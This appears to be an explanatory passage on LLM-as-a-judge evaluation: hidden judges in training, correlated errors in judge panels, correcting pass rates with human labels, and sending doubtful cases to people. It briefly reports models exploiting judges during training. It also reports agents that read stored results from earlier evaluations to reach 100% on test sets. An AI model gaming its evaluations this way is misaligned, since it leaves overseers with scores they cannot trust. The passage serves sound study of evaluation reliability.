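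These checks are an example of a hidden judge, whose scores never enter the training reward. A hidden judge can show a developer when to stop training. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's score never did this, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. The team also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the same model when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the stronger judges' scores rose, and widened or stopped narrowing when those scores stalled. The correlation between the gap and the scores had a magnitude of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Hidden judges can still be wrong, as shown by the worthless answers that did well on benchmarks.

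Changing the judge during training makes its errors harder to learn. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded. Late in training, removing half the criteria raised Claude's average score for the 8B model from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) proposes a more thorough change, in which the evaluator develops along with the model so that it can still tell the model's current answers apart.

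Li and colleagues tested several corrections for preference leakage on pairs of answers that humans had judged. In each pair, one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's errors favoured those answers by 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not help, but estimating the bias on separate examples and adjusting for it reduced the figure to 7.3 points.

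Where a program can check the answer, a developer can replace the judge's score with a verifiable reward. When Wang repeated the mathematics training with a reward for correct answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas training on judges' scores had brought no detectable improvement. The judges' scores caused the collapse to 2%, but not the smallest model's failure to learn, since that model did not improve detectably with either reward.

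Verifiable rewards also depend on keeping the model from seeing the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read stored results from earlier evaluations. Runs in which agents used these results scored 100% on six sets of tests, where clean runs had scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Fresh human checks are the most direct protection when there is no answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with human judgments that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues discovered the worthless answers in their study by reading them. But these training experiments mostly tracked quality with other models or answer keys, so they do not measure how much regular human checks would help.

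The human labels have to be new because a developer can also overfit the judge to old ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune its instructions, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

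## What a panel of judges adds

A developer can combine the verdicts of several judges instead of relying on one. If three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of questions and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, of questions. The majority of nine such judges is right on 98%. But if the judges are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is right on 80%, however many judges there are.

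Real panels fall between these extremes. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average error of *n* judges then has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would produce an equally noisy average:

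effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. This effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, no matter how many judges are added.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Three judges count as | Nine judges count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
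| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula doesn't give the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are and which of their errors coincide.

### Three small models in place of GPT-4

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models from different developers instead of a single GPT-4 judge: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team worked at Cohere. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and voted on whether the candidate's answer was correct. On Arena-Hard, the panel averaged its members' scores. The table shows kappa with human graders for the factual questions and correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking for Arena-Hard.

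| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every task. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which made it seven to eight times cheaper.

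Much of this advantage came from GPT-4 judging poorly here. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on every task and beat the panel on HotpotQA. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, so the wording of the prompt accounted for most of GPT-4's deficit.

The panel's errors did vary less from one candidate to another. On questions that required several searches, the differences between its accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as the only judge. On one of these question sets, each judge that also competed gave its own answers higher scores than any other judge did, but in a panel of three it has only one vote.

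### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges mostly did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On the MNLI items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

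The last column below shows how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had erred at the same rates but independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others.

| Test | Effective number | Best single judge | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
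| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because a developer needs labelled data to find the best judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a developer choosing one at random would, on average, have scored 4.5 points lower than the panel.

Some of the correlation may also come from the labels. If people split 51 to 49 on an item, every judge that picks the slightly less popular label counts as wrong. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. People's errors were also correlated, though less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

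All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors.

Adding more judges does little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three inference tasks and found that 32 judges counted as 1.97 to 2.23. Combining strong judges may add almost nothing. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested judges on debate speeches, combining three weak judges improved results by 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), voting among three of the best small judges tested added only 0.06 percentage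 points.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two candidates look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Their errors correlated at 0.21, so together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons on whether answers stayed on topic, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test with one observation per comparison found one 52% of the time. On mathematics and precise instructions, the choice of test rarely mattered.

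### Better judges make more similar mistakes

Hossain and colleagues tested three panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, including one made up of the strongest model from each developer. The mixed panel combines the five open models with the three leading models in the second row and three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
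|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models had the lowest effective number but the highest accuracy. Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more independent, but it also added many more errors. On 300 pairs that tested safety, however, the mixed panel was 71.3% accurate, while the majority vote of the leading models was only 68.0% accurate, below their individual average of 71%. A developer therefore needs to measure the whole panel's accuracy on the task, since neither its members' accuracy nor its effective number is enough to predict it.

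In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their similarity measure, adapted from Cohen's kappa, compares how often two models are expected to choose the same option with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so by chance. For example, if two models each assign 80% probability to the correct one of four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%.

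Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even after accounting for who developed them. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unknown. Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

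### Asking the same judge again

Running one judge several times is simpler than assembling a panel, but it removes only random variation. Suppose all judges share a bias that adds 1 point to the scores of answers with headings. Judge A's own bias adds another 0.6, while judge B's subtracts 0.4 and judge C's subtracts 0.2. If chance variation averages out over nine runs, the average score from nine runs of A is 1.6 points too high. The average from three runs each of A, B and C is 1 point too high, because the judges' individual biases cancel, leaving only the shared bias.

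In their audit of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated runs of the same judge. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, even at temperature 0.7. Five runs of Qwen3 are therefore equivalent to barely more than one independent run, and five runs of MiniMax to 1.3 to 1.4. When the predicted accuracy of the majority vote assumed independent runs, it was typically off by 7.8 points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the error to 0.8 points. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have.

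The audit illustrates the small gains with the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is an awkward example because voting amplifies errors when a judge is usually wrong. If the five votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found a much larger benefit from running the same judge repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had to score one correct answer above three others, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. Averaging its scores over eight runs at temperature 1 raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came with the first three runs.

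This result differs from the audit's because of ties. Lail and Markham counted a tie as a mistake, and averaging cut the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, a drop large enough to account for the whole gain. An average such as 7.4 can separate answers that would both get a 7 in a single run, much as G-Eval's probability-weighted scores do. Running the same judge repeatedly is therefore useful when its scores are coarse, but it doesn't add the view of a different judge.

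*CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes reducing the cost of a panel by rotating the judges over the questions. With three judges and 300 questions, each judge grades 100. This costs about as much as using one judge, if their prices are similar, and still averages out differences in how strict they are. However, each verdict comes from a single judge.

### Who sits on the panel

The make-up of a panel can decide which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues used a balanced panel, with one judge from each of their four model families, as a reference. When two of those families are compared, each candidate has one judge from its own family, so any family preference partly cancels. When the researchers used a panel in which one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel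 changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

Panels drawn from a single model family disagreed with the balanced reference panel on 22.1% of comparisons for Qwen and 58.3% for Gemma. The Gemma figure mostly reflects position bias. Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped order, and reversals count as ties, so it named a winner on at most 21.2% of pairs. At least 37 of the 58 percentage points must therefore come from pairs where Gemma tied and the balanced panel did not. The balanced panel is only a point of comparison, since it matched the human consensus on just 57.1% of the items that had one.

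A panel can still be biased even if it excludes judges from a candidate's own family. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' answers to exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate. A candidate from an unrelated developer could also benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

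With labelled data, a developer can choose judges that complement one another. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, and the judges they replaced ranked between first and sixth. The swaps raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, but its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges made the majority more accurate.

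### Errors that every member shares

Averaging or voting cannot remove an error that all the judges make. In Soumik's test of markdown against plain prose, for example, averaging the five judges would still leave a preference for markdown of 0.53 on the scale from −1 to 1. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar limit for scores. Averaging five judges' scores brought them closer to people's, but mainly by moving them towards what the judges had in common. On the two more subjective rubrics, the average score from even an unlimited number of such judges would still be slightly further from people's average than another person's score was.

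Adding a different kind of judge to a panel may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two commercial decision models and found that the errors of the two kinds of judge were still correlated. Possible reasons include a shared reluctance to award top grades, conventions the rubric left unstated and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate these explanations.

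Errors that the judges share also go undetected when the panel's own verdicts are used to measure its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the candidate's answer matched it. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. But when at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, and this settled 553 of the 600 items. An error shared by nearly all the judges on those items would have been counted as correct, so finding one would require labels from outside the panel.

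## How many human labels are still needed

A judge that often accepts bad answers inflates a model's pass rate. A developer can correct the pass rate using the judge's error rates, but needs human labels to estimate them.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge accepts good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

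observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, roughly typical of those Jain and colleagues tested, gives an observed pass rate of 0.75 + 0.21θ, where θ is the true share of good answers. A model with 70% good answers then gets a pass rate of 89.7%, and one with 50% gets 85.5%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2.

Solving the formula for θ reverses this:

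θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, subtracting 0.75 and dividing by 0.21 turns 89.7% and 85.5% back into 70% and 50%. But dividing by 0.21 makes the sampling error almost five times as large. If the judge grades 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1 point for the 89.7% and 4.6 points for the corrected 70%. A hundred human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

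That calculation assumes that the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the developer puts the specificity at 30% when it is really 25%, the corrected figure is 76% instead of 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected score:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

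Here *p* is the observed pass rate on *n* judged answers, *q*₀ is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ bad answers, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ good ones. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can bring the first term close to zero by judging more answers. The other two shrink only with more human labels. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the standard error for the example judge cannot fall below 9 points, however many answers it grades. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 3.2 points.

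Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats using the same labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction helps only if both are above about 85%. When both are 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

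In a test on the win rates of six chatbots, the correction removed most of GPT-4.1-mini's bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

Estimating a judge's specificity requires bad answers, which may be scarce. A developer needs about 72 of them to measure a specificity of 25% to within 10 percentage points. If 7.5% of answers are bad, as in the student feedback, people would have to label about 960 randomly chosen answers to find that many.

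### One correction for several models

A developer who compares several models can estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for all, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model. Lee and colleagues show that their correction then stays unbiased even when the share of good answers changes. But sensitivity and specificity can differ between models, for example because one writes more convincing mistakes or because the judge favours its own answers.

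In this invented example, the judge accepts 90% of both models' good answers, but misses more of model B's bad ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 70% | 65% |
| Bad answers the judge rejects | 70% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 72% | 76% |
| Pass rate corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 77% |

Model A is better, but the shared correction increases B's false lead from 4 points to almost 7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any calibration shared between models and to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. Calibrating separately for each model is safer, but requires human labels for every new one.

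Sharing can work when the candidates' errors are similar. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the student feedback study, reports that a correction calibrated on five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%. The best combination of 14 judges had about twice that error.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and adjusts it by the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts on a small set:

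estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 89.7% of 10,000 answers. People then label 200 other answers and accept 140 of them (70%), while the judge accepts 179 of the same 200 (89.5%). The judge's pass rate on the labelled set is 19.5 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 19.5 points from 89.7% gives an estimate of 70.2%.

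The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to evaluate. If they come from an earlier version of the model with a different share of good answers, the estimate can be biased even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. With a random sample, this method has an advantage over Lee and colleagues' correction, which uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. This method also takes into account how many of the labelled answers were good.

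In the example, the judge's verdicts follow the human labels so loosely that including them makes the estimate slightly less precise than the 200 labels alone. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts a weight, which can be zero if they don't help. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, each human label is worth this many labels used without a judge:

value of a human label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

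Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The table shows roughly how many labels are needed for 95% confidence intervals of two widths when 70% of answers are good.

| Correlation (ρ) | Value of one label | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful judge) | 1 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.32 (the example judge) | 1.11 | 290 | 1,815 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 242 | 1,513 |
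| 0.71 | 2 | 161 | 1,008 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 61 | 383 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, a developer needs hundreds of human labels per model to tell close competitors apart. Dorner and colleagues report that an equivalent method from 2018, used with measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, made human labels only about 10% more efficient. In later studies with language models, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

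### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove mathematically why these gains are modest. In their setting, people label a random sample of answers as good or bad, and the judge gives verdicts of the same kind. They first show that no unbiased method using only these labels and verdicts can be more precise than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, so the saving in human labels depends entirely on ρ.

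If a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate is right, then ρ² is at most ½, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A short argument shows why. For two yes-or-no variables, ρ² is the product of two differences:

ρ² = (share of rejected answers that are bad − share of accepted answers that are bad) × (share of bad answers rejected − share of good answers rejected)

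Suppose a candidate gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge makes at least 10 errors. If the judge misses 4 of the bad answers, it catches 6. It must then make at least 6 other errors, and these can only be rejections of good answers. At least half of its rejections are therefore wrong, and the same holds for any other number of missed answers. The first difference can't exceed ½ and the second can't exceed 1, so their product is at most ½. (This assumes that the judge rejects bad answers more often than good ones. A similar argument covers the opposite case.)

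The limit of two is a best case. The table compares three judges that each agree with the true labels on 90 of the 100 answers.

| Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | ρ² | Value of one human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 | 1 |

All three have the same raw agreement, but the last one accepts everything and saves no labels at all.

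Dorner and colleagues found that the possible reduction in human labels on MMLU and MT-Bench was almost always below a factor of two, and often much smaller on MMLU. The exception was when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

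### When the limit does not apply

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the candidate. With a judge that makes half as many, one human label can be worth up to four. This is realistic when the judge is the stronger model, or when checking is much easier than answering because the judge can run tests or has a verified solution.

Win rates can also fall outside the theorem, because a model that wins half its comparisons scores 50%, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. If the judge's errors favour neither side, ρ² is (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is its agreement with the labels. At 85% agreement, GPT-4's headline figure on MT-Bench, a human label used with the judge is worth 1.96 labels used alone, so the judge only about halves the number needed. At 95.6%, the agreement of Claude Opus 4.6 with the correct answers on JudgeBench, a label is worth almost six.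 A reduction that large is unlikely with human preferences, because people disagree too much with one another.

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that has a small bias but less random error. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates as the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, with the error rates kept within plausible bounds.

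Shen and colleagues estimate these bounds from a small human-labelled set, so their method still needs labels, although a developer could take the bounds from outside knowledge instead. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 failures that people had found, the method would consider only detection rates from about 67% to 87%. The method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to as much as 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these maximum reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

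Selecting items deliberately instead of at random can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random subsets of the data and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models in each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full data. On average, this needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate the correlation equally accurately. The method relies on the other models being a useful guide to where people and the judge will disagree, which is less likely if all the models share an error.

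### When failures are rare

Even a very accurate judge can be wrong about most of the answers it flags as bad. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags 95% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 95 bad ones and 999 good ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged answers are actually bad.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety, excessive praise or a false claim. The judges run after the answers have been sent, and analysts use their flags to decide what to fix. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

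The team ran most judges several times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It chose the model separately for each kind of failure. It also rewrote many rubrics so that borderline cases passed. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise flagged any answer with three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave specific corrections. The new rubric flagged an answer only if praise dominated it.

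The team tested the judges on 2,482 invented cases, and also on 570 severe failures that any acceptable judge should catch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Severe failures caught, lowest of 21 judges | 73.3% | 100% |

Repeated runs can't account for the whole improvement. Five of the 21 judges still ran only once, including the reading-level judge, which flagged 11.3% of cases before the changes and none afterwards. That judge got a new model and a new rubric. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

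The rise from 24 correct flags to 43 may also overstate the improvement. The team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so it may have dismissed some real failures in the first check. It also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

People had to check only 88 flags to find out how many were right. Finding out how many ordinary failures the judges missed takes many more labels, because people have to check answers that nobody flagged. If one unflagged answer in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains one bad answer on average. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would have to label about 3,000 unflagged answers and find no failures. The severe cases can't be used to estimate how many ordinary failures the judges missed, because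 the team designed them to be unmistakable.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can also use fewer human labels by trusting the judge only when it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method finds how confident the judge must be for its verdicts to meet that target.

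To find this threshold, Jung and colleagues used about 500 comparisons that people had already judged. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it step by step, calculating the highest disagreement rate still plausible given the data at each step and stopping before it exceeded the limit. When they used the observed disagreement rate instead, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, the verdicts on new Chatbot Arena comparisons met the 85% target in only 54% of 1,000 trials. The full method met it in 91%.

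The judge's stated confidence is unreliable because it tends to be higher than the rate at which people agree with its verdicts. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences to simulate a different annotator, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each verdict. Confidence was low when the simulated annotators disagreed. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval data, this reduced the average gap between confidence and human agreement from about 22 percentage points to 10.

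To save money, the method had a small model judge each pair first. If that model was unsure, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 was also unsure. If none of the three was confident enough, the pair got no verdict. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the three models together gave verdicts on 63.2% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

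A developer can also send the undecided pairs to people. For 10,000 comparisons, that would take about 3,680 human labels plus the 500 for calibration, 58% fewer than labeling every pair. Dropping the undecided pairs would require fewer labels still, but it could distort the ranking because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, judges may be less certain about some candidates than others. People are also likely to disagree more about the undecided pairs, so one label per pair may not be enough. When several people judged the same pair, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority on undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the rest.

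The guarantee applies to the judge's verdicts on average, not to each candidate. At 85% agreement, about 950 of the 6,320 automatic verdicts would still differ from people's. If most of those 950 favoured the same model, they could change which model wins.

The method also assumes that a judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn that this may not hold in practice, and they train a separate model to estimate confidence. *SCOPE*, a newer method that also lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, was motivated by the same concern that judges are often confident when they are wrong.

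### Checking a judge before relying on it

A developer without thousands of labels can still test a judge for known faults. Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol based on their study of 21 judges. Google published similar advice in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends measuring whether scores are stable, comparing them with expert decisions using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several judges. The first five rows below list the protocol's steps, and the last two give Google's advice on using several judges.

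| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report kappa alongside raw agreement | A judge that mostly gives the commonest verdict | Errors that favour one candidate |
| Show each pair in both orders | Position bias | Bias towards length, formatting or its own answers |
| Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without stored responses | Random variation | Errors the judge repeats every time |
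| Use at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness | A judge that shares people's tastes but can't recognise a right answer | Problems specific to the developer's task |
| If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | A judge that is repeatable because it follows position | Biases just below the threshold |
| Give each criterion its own judge | Good writing that raises the score for accuracy | A badly chosen criterion |
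| Compare at least two different models | Unclear cases, or a judge whose scores have drifted | Errors that the models share |

The 0.10 threshold is lenient. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a position bias of 0.094, which by the study's definition means one position wins about 59% of comparisons instead of 50%. That is enough to decide a close contest if a developer doesn't balance the order of the answers.

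Google suggests that tracking agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. A useful warning sign is when the models start to disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the evaluations are still reliable, because models can make the same errors, as those in Kohli's panel did.

The protocol from Norman and colleagues could be completed cheaply using only public benchmarks, which already have human labels. But a judge's rank varies so much between benchmarks that passing is weak evidence that it will work on a new task. Google's comparison with expert decisions provides better evidence if the experts label the developer's own data. The sample also needs enough bad answers to measure the judge's specificity.

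A judge that passes these checks may need them again after an update. At MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade to the model behind one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. Rohlfs and colleagues had to investigate to establish that only the measurement had changed.
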